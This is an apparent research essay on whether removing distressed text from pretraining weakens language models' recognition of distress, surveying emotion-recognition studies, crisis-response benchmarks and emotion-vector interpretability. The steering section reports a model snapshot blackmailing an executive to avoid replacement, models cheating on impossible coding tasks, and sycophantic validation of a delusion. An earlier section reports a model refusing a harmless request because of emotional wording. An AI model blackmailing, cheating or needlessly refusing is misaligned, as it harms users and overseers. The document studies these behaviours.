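Written guidance worked much better. Clinicians on the team helped write a protocol for acknowledging a disclosure, checking whether the person is safe and connecting them with support. The protocol and the labels together cut faulty replies on the Reddit posts to between 1.9% and 3.3%. Some of this gain may come from overlap between the protocol and the list of faults, which the same team adapted. Even so, the models could evidently write much better replies than they did by default.

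The EmoRSS study found that emotional wording can also prevent people from getting help with something unrelated. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a user wants advice on writing a story about a deception. Llama-3.1-8B listed the steps when the request began with calm sentences, but declined and suggested a mental health professional when the request began with racing thoughts and deep distress.

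Miao and colleagues traced part of this effect to a shift in the activations towards refusal and used steering to reverse that shift. The share of harmless emotional requests that got no substantive answer fell from about 21% on Llama-3.1-8B and 23% on Qwen3-8B to 7.29% on both. But 18 of the 61 Qwen answers that had acknowledged the user's feelings became direct answers that no longer did.

Larger models do better but have a similar weakness. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, along with a checklist of what a good final reply should do. The median of 25 leading models satisfied 71.4% of the checklist, weighted by importance, and the best satisfied 88.4%. The median model almost always avoided harmful suggestions (94.5%) and moralising (98.2%), but met only 46.0% of the criteria for calming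 the person down.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians recommended, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, and in 94.5% of them the model still directed the user to some human help.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the knowledge to do better. They showed each model pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model had failed. For criteria that accounted for 85.0% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion after reading the criterion, but didn't prefer that reply otherwise. The model couldn't tell the replies apart for criteria that accounted for only 4.1% of the lost marks. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from what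 the models treat as a good reply, which post-training heavily influences, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

These three studies tested ordinary models and didn't compare filtered with unfiltered pretraining, so they give no reason to blame filtering for the failures. They show that reading about distress isn't enough to make a model respond well to it, but not whether such reading is necessary. A filtered model might benefit less from the clinicians' protocol, because an instruction to validate someone's feelings is useful only if the model can work out what those feelings are and find words that suit the person.

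### A message that only hints

Indirect messages are where missing text seems most likely to matter. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) contrasts explicit statements, such as "I want to kill myself", with implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me". Some people give even less away. Here is a fuller version of the earlier invented example, in which someone gives the dog to a sister:

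"I had a productive weekend! My bills are on autopay, I've written down my passwords for my niece, and my sister's taking the dog on Friday. I feel lighter than I have in months. Can you help me write her a note about his food and his walks?"

The request itself is harmless. Several of the message's details come from a scenario in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), in which a person puts the utilities on automatic payment, writes down passwords and leaves documents in a folder for a niece. The models in that study praised the person as "practical" and "responsible" and missed that the person was preparing for suicide.

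To notice the hint, readers must know that people sometimes settle their affairs and give away what they love before a suicide attempt. They must also know that people do the same before moving abroad or going into hospital, and that feeling lighter could mean either that a problem is over or that the person has decided to die. No single detail shows which explanation is right. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, tells its coders to look for patterns and cumulative weight in such indirect signs. Under its rules, even "I hate living" doesn't count as suicidal thinking if it is the only warning sign and clearly a reaction to circumstances.

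Ordinary models respond inconsistently even to much plainer signals. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the model acknowledged the risk in its first reply to 85% of messages that mentioned past self-injury, but only 27% of those that mentioned past suicidal thoughts. Separate safety filters can also miss a lot. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) found in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* that OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged only 41.9% of 900 simulated crisis messages, although about 91% of the messages stated the danger directly. But the messages covered abuse, neglect and other crises that the filter wasn't designed for, and most of the researchers work for Verily, whose competing filter caught 99.0%.

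In a good reply to the message about the dog, the model might say that these are a lot of arrangements to make at once, ask what is behind them, and ask plainly whether the writer is thinking about suicide. It would not congratulate the writer or recite an emergency script. If the answer is yes, the model should check whether the writer is in immediate danger, give a local crisis line, and encourage them to contact someone they trust. If the writer is moving to Canada, the model should help with the note. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, gives higher scores to replies that check on safety and ask follow-up questions in a crisis, and lower scores to replies that wrongly assume there is one.

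The table lists the sources from which a model could learn what this reply requires, and how a distress filter might affect them. The last column is a judgement, since no one has measured these effects.

| What the model needs to know | Where it could learn it | Likely effect of a distress filter |
|---|---|---|
| Settling one's affairs can be a warning sign | Prevention guides, clinical textbooks, memoirs by bereaved relatives | Guides and textbooks mostly stay; many memoirs go |
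| How people hint at suicide when they don't want to name it | Forum posts, letters, novels | The hints may stay, but much of the text that reveals their meaning goes |
| Innocent reasons for the same behaviour | Advice on moving house, retirement or surgery | Stays |
| How to ask about suicide, and how people answer | Helpline training, interviews, conversations in fiction | Training material may stay; many of the answers go |
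| Where to send someone for help | Public health pages | Mostly stays |

The second row describes what can happen when a filter removes whole documents. A cheerful paragraph about rehoming a dog would pass a distress filter by itself, but if it appears in a memoir that later describes the writer's suicide attempt, the filter may delete the entire memoir. The model would then read such paragraphs mainly in documents where nothing terrible happens next.

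Suppose 1,000 documents describe someone settling their affairs and giving away a pet, and in 50 of them the person is planning suicide. Most of those 50 also express despair, so a filter might delete 90% of them, along with 3% of the other 950. That leaves 5 documents about suicide and about 922 about something else. The share in which the behaviour is a warning sign has fallen from 5% to about 0.5%, so a model trained on the remaining documents might treat a user's cheerful request for help giving away a dog as good news. A filter that removed only the distressed sentences would keep a memoir's description of these preparations but delete the part that explains them. A prevention guide that lists the warning signs could correct the model's estimate, if the model applies the list to a cheerful request like this one.

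## How much emotional text a model needs

A filter rarely removes every example of what it targets, so a developer needs to know how much text expressing distress has to remain. No published experiment seems to have pretrained models on different amounts of this text and compared how well they understand emotion. Indirect evidence comes from how models represent emotion internally, how early similar representations form, and what happens when a model is given extra text of this kind.

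### Emotion vectors

In an Anthropic study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "worthless". They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear could describe a character's shaking hands but couldn't call the character afraid.

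The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If aₑ is the average for emotion e and ā is the average across all the emotions, the emotion vector is

vₑ = aₑ − ā

Subtracting ā removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these can affect the measurement but are unrelated to emotion.

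One test of whether the emotion vectors track meaning and not just wording varied only the dose in a cheerful message from a user who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants help getting more. At 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers, although nothing in the message expresses fear. Early layers showed no clear difference. Negation gave a similar result. Early layers responded to "sad" in a phrase such as "not feeling sad", but the response had almost disappeared by the late layers.

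The writers of the Tylenol message and the earlier message about the dog both sound cheerful. A model can learn that the Tylenol dose is dangerous from a guide with no emotion in it. But it may need to train on writing about suicide to recognize the danger in the dog message, and a distress filter would delete some of that writing.

### What the vectors do to behaviour

Steering with these vectors changes what the model does. In one set of test scenarios, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time, though the released model rarely does this. When Anthropic steered the snapshot towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations, the rate rose to 72%. Steering towards "calm" at the same strength reduced it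 to zero.

On coding tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. Its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm while it cheated, so a developer can't rely on that text to detect the internal pattern of desperation.

The unpleasant emotions in these results didn't all have the same effect. Steering towards either "sad" or "happy" reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. A filter that treated all negative emotion in the training data alike might therefore weaken patterns that restrain bad behaviour as well as patterns that encourage it.

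Steering towards the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" also had a drawback, because it made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered towards "loving" encouraged the belief. Steering away from the same emotions made the model harsher.

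### What the model inherits from pretraining

Anthropic also compared how active the emotion vectors were in the base model and the finished model just before each began its reply. The activity patterns correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. Post-training had made "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. The researchers conclude that the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining, and that post-training adjusts when they activate.

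The comparison is good evidence that the base model already had these representations. It doesn't show which texts produced them, because Anthropic didn't vary the pretraining data. The finished model's extra gloom appeared during post-training, so filtering gloomy text out of the pretraining data might not have prevented it.

The same vectors respond to the emotions of a user, a fictional character or the assistant, although the model can also tell different speakers' emotions apart. Weakening a model's concept of despair to make the assistant calmer is therefore risky, because the model may need that concept to understand a despairing user.

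### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic suggests choosing pretraining text that emphasizes "examples of healthy emotional regulation", such as people recovering from setbacks and expressing their feelings in a balanced way. Its researchers add that linking some of these examples to AI characters, or to Claude specifically, could make them more effective. They say they are highly uncertain about the best approach, and they haven't tested this one.

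The proposal is to increase the share of one kind of text, and it doesn't call for deleting text that shows distress. The two could even conflict, because a story about someone coping with panic has to show the panic. A distress filter might therefore delete examples Anthropic wants to include. When discussing how to train a calmer model, the researchers also warn that suppressing all representations of negative emotion could leave it unable to recognise or respond properly to situations that call for concern.

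### Do other models have emotion vectors?

Claude's training data is private, so a replication on open models is useful. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. Each model wrote one set of stories, and the researchers tested both models on both sets.

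In each layer, the researchers found the direction along which the emotion vectors vary most and compared the emotions' positions along it with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation was 0.76 in Apertus's best layer and 0.83 in Gemma's, compared with the 0.81 Anthropic had found in Claude.

The open models did less well on arousal, the vertical axis of Russell's circle. In Claude, the second main direction had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. In the open models, the correlation was at most 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories and 0.21 when Apertus did. Arousal matters here because it separates panic from exhausted despair. But both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the weak result may be partly due to the stories rather than the models.

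Finding the pleasant–unpleasant axis again is a modest test. Anthropic's researchers weren't surprised to find it in Claude, and suspected that a simple analysis of the emotion words alone would show something similar. The replication also used post-trained models and didn't test whether steering with the vectors changes behaviour.

Apertus can separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions even though its developers filtered its training data for toxicity. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), lists this filtering as part of making the pretraining data compliant. Apertus has a slightly lower correlation than Gemma, but this isn't evidence that the filter did harm, because the two models also differ in design, other training data and post-training. Apertus also doesn't show what would happen without distressed text, since a toxicity filter would probably leave most quietly sad writing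 in place.

### How early such directions form

If a model forms a concept early in pretraining, it may need little text to learn it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this with directions for four character traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They used 17 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining.

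At each point, the researchers prompted the model with a description of a character who has the trait or its opposite, and let it continue. From the coherent continuations that showed the intended character, they found a direction for the trait, called a "persona vector". They then steered the model with this vector and had another model judge whether the steered model's writing showed more of the trait.

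Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early copies of the model could also steer the finished chat model. The vectors may have formed even earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherently.

The 0.22% figure is a share of all the text in the training run, emotional or not. The run covered at least 5 trillion tokens, so 0.22% is at least 11 billion tokens, roughly the length of 100,000 novels. If 2% of that text expressed distress, as in the invented corpus used earlier, the model would already have read about 220 million tokens expressing distress.

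These traits aren't emotions, either. "Evil" here means a disposition to harm or manipulate people, which a calm character can have. Impoliteness is close to toxicity, but none of the four resembles grief or fear. In CrystalCoder, where She and colleagues did study emotions, anger became steerable only about two-thirds of the way through training. Whether a concept forms early may therefore depend on the model, the concept or the method.

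Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil forms early because it is simple and common online, whereas humour requires a better grasp of how people use language. They didn't vary the training text to test this. When they repeated the experiment on Apertus, humour was easier to steer than in OLMo-3, so humour doesn't develop slowly in every model.

The first usable vectors were also rough, with a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions (an angle of more than 70°). In both OLMo-3 and Apertus, the "evil" continuations showed more cruelty for its own sake as training went on. A model may therefore learn a crude version of a concept quickly but need much more text to refine it.

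### How often a fact has to appear

Facts are easier to count than emotions. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues counted how often pairs of related terms, such as a country and its capital, appeared together in the training text. They then tested whether the model had a simple internal representation of the relation between the terms.

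For each of 25 kinds of relation, they approximated the model's processing with a linear formula:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the activation from which the model predicts the answer, such as "trumpet". W and b stay the same for every musician. If the formula captures how the model works, researchers can use it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model predicts "guitar". Merullo and colleagues treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits succeeded.

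The table gives the average number of joint appearances above which relations consistently met this standard.

| Model | Joint appearances per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

Some relations below these thresholds were linear too. The larger OLMo model needed fewer examples than the smaller one, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

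A thousand appearances is very few in OLMo-7B's corpus of about 2 trillion tokens, or one for every 2 billion tokens. When they occurred during training made no difference. A pair that appears 50,000 times in the whole corpus would pass this threshold after about 2% of training, if its appearances were evenly spread. This may be why models form common concepts so early.

The thresholds don't show how many sad documents a model needs. A program can count mentions of a capital city by searching for its name, but it can't count despair this way because a passage can express despair without using any particular word. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for future work. Their results are also correlations, so frequency may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how many different contexts a fact appears in.

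If a model needs a minimum number of passages to learn how people behave in an emotional situation, a filter would damage its emotional knowledge unevenly. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 passages and the filter deletes 90% of the passages about each situation. Grief for a parent might appear in a million passages, of which 100,000 would remain. The calm that some people feel after deciding to die might appear in only 5,000, and the remaining 500 would be too few.

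A larger corpus could make up for filtering if the number of emotional examples is what matters, but not if their share of the text is. The evidence is mixed. In Li and colleagues' tiny models, a rare concept overlapped less with others as its share of the data grew. Merullo and colleagues found that how linearly a model represented facts tracked the number of times they had appeared in training. That number rises as training goes on, while a fact's share of a well-mixed corpus stays about the same.

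### Adding distressed text

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried the opposite of filtering in *MentalBERT*. They continued the pretraining of two general language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 13.7 million sentences from seven Reddit forums, including r/depression, r/SuicideWatch and r/Anxiety. These models fill in missing words instead of writing replies, and they are very small by current standards, with 110 million parameters in the BERT version.

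The researchers then fine-tuned the original and the further-trained models on eight labelled datasets. The table shows F1 scores for the RoBERTa pair. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

| Task (dataset) | RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (eRisk) | 92.25 | 93.38 | +1.13 |
| Depression (CLPsych) | 66.07 | 69.71 | +3.64 |
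| Depression (Depression_Reddit) | 95.11 | 94.23 | −0.88 |
| Suicide risk level (UMD) | 60.26 | 58.58 | −1.68 |
| Suicidal tweets (T-SID) | 88.76 | 89.01 | +0.25 |
| Type of disorder (SWMH) | 72.03 | 72.16 | +0.13 |
| Cause of everyday stress (SAD) | 67.53 | 68.44 | +0.91 |
| Stress (Dreaddit) | 80.56 | 81.76 | +1.20 |

The extra pretraining raised the average score by about 0.6 points. The largest gain came on a test set of 300 examples, where a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. Results for the two BERT models were equally mixed on the three depression datasets, with changes of −2.34, −0.12 and +3.72.

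Better general pretraining helped more. The original RoBERTa, which was trained on no special collection of distressed text, beat the original BERT by 3.3 to 4.2 points on all three depression datasets. These models may have already been trained on enough ordinary text to recognise depression in a post, so more examples added little. Fine-tuning may also have hidden a larger difference, as it may have in the Longpre study.

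Clinical writing was a poor substitute for personal writing on one of the tests. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with further training on clinical notes, scored 75.41 on eRisk, compared with 88.54 for ordinary BERT. On CLPsych, however, it scored about 2.6 points higher than BERT. A distress filter would probably leave more of the clinical writing than of the personal accounts, so the eRisk result is a reason for caution about filtering, although the CLPsych result doesn't support that concern.

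### Adding hostile text

HateBERT's developers applied the same method to abusive language. They continued BERT's pretraining on 43.4 million tokens from Reddit communities banned for hateful, offensive or abusive content, according to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), which tests similar methods on legal text. HateBERT then outperformed BERT on three datasets covering offensive language, abuse and hate speech.

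This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that models recognise hostility better when they have read more of it. The added text was only 43 million tokens, less than 1% of the 11 billion that OLMo-3 had read by the time persona vectors appeared. But BERT had already learned general English, and the added text was concentrated abuse. The same text scattered through a huge web corpus might teach a model less.

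### How newer general models compare

Newer general models can do much better than MentalBERT without training specifically on mental-health forums. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several models on messages from Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service. The messages came from conversations about grief in which the people seeking help had identified themselves as Black. Social work researchers had labelled 493 of the messages, each with one of 37 emotions. Gong and colleagues also merged these labels into 14, 7 and 3 broader categories, the last set being positive, negative and neutral.

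| Model | 37 emotions | 14 categories | 7 categories | 3 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 3.5% | 20.9% | 27.0% | 58.2% |
| MentalBERT | 14.6% | 37.1% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.9% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.9% | 64.5% | 66.7% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.8% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 84.4% |

The Llama and Mistral models are far larger than MentalBERT, and their prompts included a definition of every emotion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of either general or distressed pretraining text. It shows that specialized pretraining on distressed posts can't make up for other weaknesses. The Llama and Mistral models are also older and smaller than today's best systems, so their scores provide little evidence about the limits of those systems.

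Even the best model in the table was much better at broad distinctions than at fine ones. Some of that difference is due to chance, because guessing is easier with fewer categories. After correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does, Mistral-7B scores 0.63 on the three broad categories and 0.40 on the 37 emotions, where 1 is perfect.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the labels. A model that answers "hopeless" when the human label is "worthlessness" gets no credit, although both may describe the message well. In one of the more serious errors, Llama-3.2-3B labelled a message "hopeful" because the writer mentioned a son who understood. The writer, who used features of African American Language, was describing how alone they felt, with hardly anyone else who understood. To avoid such mistakes, a model may need training text that expresses distress in many dialects and circumstances, and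 a large amount of emotional text wouldn't guarantee that variety.

### Can later training fill the gap?

A developer might filter the pretraining text and teach the model about emotions afterwards. Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026) tested the second step in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*. They had a language model generate therapy-style conversations and turn them into about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with explanations. They fine-tuned four small open models on these questions and explanations, then tested the models on EmoBench, a human-written benchmark.

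EmoBench's "understanding" questions ask what someone feels and why. Its "awareness" questions ask what would be a good way to act or respond.

| Model | Understanding: before | Understanding: after | Awareness: before | Awareness: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 29.0% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
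| Gemma-7B | 19.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Mistral and Llama improved a lot, while Qwen and Gemma hardly changed. (The abstract gives Mistral's final scores as 20.5% and 60.0%, which don't match the paper's table.) Even without fine-tuning, Qwen beat the fine-tuned versions of the other three models on both measures.

Llama's gain probably overstates what it learned about emotions. The questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25% on awareness, but Llama started at 13%. A model that scores so far below chance may be failing to answer in the required format, and fine-tuning would fix that. Sreedar and colleagues report that their training made the models' output format more reliable.

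The experiment also can't show that later training repairs the damage from a filter, because nobody had removed distressed text from these models' pretraining data. Fine-tuning may have helped Mistral and Llama use what they had already learned in pretraining. A model that had never learned how shame differs from guilt might need far more than 3,000 questions. The questions also came from a model that had presumably been trained on plenty of human writing about emotion. This kind of repair would therefore depend on someone training a model without the filter.

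### Coarse and fine distinctions

These results suggest that a model needs little emotional text to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones and much more to make fine distinctions between emotions. This is an inference, since none of the studies varied the amount of distressed text in pretraining. Three findings support the first part. The pleasant–unpleasant axis appears in very different models, usable directions for some broad traits form early in training, and adding millions of distressed sentences barely improved the detection of depression. The second part is consistent with two other findings, that early directions keep changing for a long time and that models that can recognise a negative message often misidentify the emotion.

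An ordinary distress filter is unlikely to destroy a model's coarse recognition of emotion, because it would leave so much distressed text in the corpus. The 30 million distressed documents that the hypothetical filter missed in a 15-trillion-token corpus would contain about 30 billion tokens, about 700 times as much text as HateBERT's developers used to further train BERT.

Fine distinctions between feelings depend more on which documents remain. If a filter mostly leaves in passages that only hint at a feeling, the model might still learn that "I'm fine, just tired" can be a bad sign, but have fewer chances to learn whether the writer was exhausted, ashamed or thinking about suicide.

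## Does the evidence on toxicity carry over to sadness, fear and despair?

No published experiment seems to have removed sad, frightened or despairing text from a pretraining corpus and then tested how well the model handled emotion. Li and colleagues found that models became easier to steer after training on some toxic text. They leave to future work whether the same holds for anything besides toxicity. Mendu and colleagues plan to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered corpora, but their filter targets harmful content rather than distress.

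The closest experiments add distressed text rather than remove it. In *Domain-specific Continued Pretraining of Language Models for Capturing Long Context*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two more models, XLNet and Longformer, on the Reddit posts used for MentalBERT. One of their tests is to identify the cause of a person's distress, such as work, relationships or medication. The extra posts raised RoBERTa's F1 from 36.5 to 47.6 and BERT's from 34.9 to 39.7. XLNet and Longformer already scored about 49 without the posts, and their scores changed by less than a point. All four models had already been trained on plenty of general text, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model is trained on almost no distressed text.

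### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a loss therefore rests on an argument from toxicity:

1. Removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity and harder to steer away from it.
2. It does so because the model sees fewer examples of the concept.
3. A distress filter would likewise remove most examples of distress.
4. The remaining text would not make up for them.
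5. Later training would not repair the loss.

If all five premises are true, a distress filter would leave a model worse at recognising distress and harder to steer. Premise 2 links the toxicity evidence to distress, because a shortage of examples could affect any concept. If the cause were specific to abuse, the evidence would not apply to grief.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If each of the five premises independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 17% (0.7⁵). But a smaller loss is still possible if some premises are only partly true, for example if a filter removes a third of the examples instead of most.

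### Premise 1: removing toxic text weakens a model

Longpre and colleagues found that models got worse at recognizing toxicity with each stricter toxicity filter. The evidence on steering is weaker, because Li and colleagues did not train a control model on extra harmless text. Rathi and Radford even found that removing medical tokens from the pretraining data made refusals easier to teach, although a model needs little understanding of a subject to refuse all of it. Premise 1 is probably true for recognition but uncertain for steering.

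Even if the same is true of distress, the toxicity experiments measure how well a model avoids toxic text, and developers rarely want a model to avoid sad text in the same way. They want it to respond well to people in distress. A model that replies to a widow without any sadness may have responded badly, even though it would get a perfect score on a test that penalizes sad words.

Steering a model towards happiness can make its replies incoherent. In an example from She and colleagues, the unsteered model responded with sympathy and an offer to help the user feel better. When steered towards happiness, it produced disconnected phrases about sharing, joy and sunny weather. A useful measure of steerability for distress would have to check that the model's replies remain calm, coherent and responsive to the user's feelings.

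### Premise 2: the cause is a shortage of examples

A toxicity filter also removes slang, arguments and fiction, and in the Longpre study, leaving out books alone made models worse at recognizing toxicity. The filtered models may have lost more than examples of abuse, such as the informal language they needed to learn what people mean when they speak casually.

The number of examples is also a poor guide to how well a model recognises an emotion. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 Reddit comments, had three to five people label each one with any of 27 emotions or as neutral, and fine-tuned BERT to predict the labels. Grief, the rarest emotion, got an F1 of 0, so the model never identified it correctly. But fear, also infrequent, scored 0.60, while the far more common annoyance scored 0.34.

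The words people use may explain the difference. Frightened people often write "scared" or "afraid", whereas the only words strongly associated with grief were "died" and "RIP". Demszky and colleagues suggest that people express some emotions less explicitly, so readers need more context to recognize them. These frequencies come from the fine-tuning data, but if people also express grief less explicitly in pretraining text, a model would need more examples of grief than of fear to learn both equally well.

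Experiments that change how much practice a model gets provide some support for the premise. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), a thesis, describes work by Tian and colleagues, who hid sentiment words more often than other words during pretraining so that the model had to predict them more often. Models such as RoBERTa then did better at sentiment analysis. Tian and colleagues also added other training objectives, so the extra practice may not account for all of the improvement.

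Anger could be a better test, because it is a negative emotion that often appears in toxic text. In GoEmotions, the five words most strongly associated with anger include "hate" and two forms of one swear word, and the list for annoyance includes "stupid" and "dumb". The lists for sadness, fear and grief contain no swear words or insults. Demszky and colleagues kept mildly vulgar comments in the dataset because they considered these comments "central to learning about negative emotions".

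A toxicity filter should therefore remove a lot of angry writing and relatively little sad writing. If filtering weakens emotion recognition by leaving too few examples, a model trained on filtered text should be worse at recognising anger than a matched model trained on unfiltered text, but hardly any worse at recognising grief. If it is equally worse at both, the cause is probably something broader. Anyone who already has such a pair of models could check this without new pretraining.

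The result would be informative but not decisive. Demszky and colleagues removed comments with strongly offensive words, so GoEmotions leaves out the harshest anger. People also seem to express anger more openly than grief, so filtering might cause a model to lose each in a different way.

### Premise 3: a distress filter would remove most examples

Sadness and fear appear throughout fiction, news, medicine and history, so they are hard to remove by deleting documents. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on 10 million web documents. It labelled most of them neutral or happy, with a long tail of other emotions. Each document received a single label, so a page labelled happy may also describe a frightening week in hospital.

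To see the difficulty, suppose a corpus has one million documents of 1,000 tokens each. In 20,000 of them, mostly forum posts and memoirs, someone's distress takes up 600 tokens. Another 180,000, such as novels, news stories and medical case reports, each contain one 100-token passage of distress.

The 20,000 mainly distressed documents contain 12 million distressed tokens, and the other 180,000 documents with some distressed text contain 18 million. A perfect filter for mainly distressed documents would delete 2% of the corpus and leave 60% of the distressed text. To remove all of it, the developer would have to delete 20% of the corpus in total, including much of its fiction and news. A filter that removed only the distressed passages would delete far less, but it would leave gaps in the stories. The model might read about a character's recovery without reading about what the character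 recovered from.

A real filter would also make mistakes. Reichman and colleagues asked three people and three large language models whether narrative passages mainly expressed a given emotion. The people's majority answer matched the models' on only 53% of the passages for sadness and 55% for fear. The models had accepted half the passages and rejected half, so random answers would have matched theirs about 50% of the time. All three people gave the same answer on 81% of the sadness passages, which suggests ambiguity wasn't the main problem.

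Classifiers do much better on explicit self-harm. HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues' small classifier, had a precision and recall of 0.88 on toxic self-harm pages, compared with 0.59 and 0.44 on hate and violence. The labels came from a GPT-4 model, not people, so these figures partly measure how well one model copies another. A weak classifier can also be enough if the developer doesn't mind deleting harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that lowering a low-quality classifier's threshold could make filtering highly effective, given enough pretraining compute.

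Premise 3 is therefore probably false for distress in general, unless the developer is willing to delete a great deal of text. It is much more plausible for first-person despair, because people write about their own despair mainly in forums, diaries, letters and memoirs, where the distress often fills the document. Writing about other people's despair is spread more thinly across documents, and much of it is calm enough to pass the filter.

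### Premise 4: the remaining text would not make up for the loss

A model can learn a lot from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and that people could still get basic French out of it. A distress filter would leave far more text expressing distress in the training data than those few words of French.

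But when a French phrase appears in an English document, the English around it often suggests what it means. In one example, the writer says in English that he isn't the cleverest man in the world and then says in French that he isn't an idiot. A hint of despair usually has no such explanation nearby, and a distress filter would tend to delete the text that explains it. Using a larger model may not solve the problem either. In the medical experiment, filtering set larger models back further relative to an unfiltered model.

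What a model can learn from the remaining text also depends on what kind of text it is. Suppose there are two large, otherwise ordinary corpora, and a model trained on each receives this message: "I've stopped picking up when my sister calls. It's easier on her."

The first corpus contains every psychology textbook but no first-person accounts of suffering. It has no diaries, support forums or sad songs, and the textbooks leave out patients' own words. A model trained on it could learn the symptoms of depression, how treatments work, which warning signs matter and what a clinician should ask. It could explain to a student that depressed people often withdraw from relatives and feel they are a burden.

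The model might even apply that knowledge to the message, since "easier on her" fits the textbook's description of feeling like a burden. But without examples, it would have had no practice at matching such descriptions to what people say. It also couldn't learn how people joke about despair, apologise for it or change the subject, or which well-meant replies make them stop talking. It would probably do best on messages that resemble a case report.

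Ji and colleagues compared versions of BERT that had additional training on different kinds of text, which gives a rough idea of what clinical text can and can't replace. Their two papers together contain enough scores to average F1 over eight tests of depression, stress and suicide risk.

| Model | Additional text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 75.0 |
| BioBERT | Biomedical research articles | 73.8 |
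| ClinicalBERT | Clinical notes | 72.4 |
| MentalBERT | Posts from mental-health forums | 76.1 |

Training on professional writing about illness didn't help on average, while training on posts by people who were struggling helped slightly. A single test, eRisk, accounts for nearly all of BioBERT's shortfall and almost two-thirds of ClinicalBERT's, so the ranking depends heavily on that test. All four models had also been trained on general text, which the textbook model's corpus only partly resembles.

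The second imaginary corpus, by contrast, is full of first-person suffering but contains no account of recovery or help. The model would probably recognise the message about the sister at once, because it would have been trained on thousands like it, written in many dialects by people in many situations. It could vividly describe what despair is like.

If every despairing post in a model's corpus were followed by another despairing post or by nothing, the model couldn't learn how to respond to despair. A base model would tend to continue a despairing message in the same voice. Its corpus would contain no evidence that such feelings can pass, that treatment can work, or that a question from a stranger can help, so it might treat the writer's hopelessness as an accurate view of the future.

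Ordinary base models already have this kind of weakness. Mendu and colleagues gave six of them the openings of web pages and used a classifier to judge the continuations. When an opening related to self-harm but wasn't toxic, the models continued it with toxic text about 15% of the time, the highest rate among the five kinds of harm tested.

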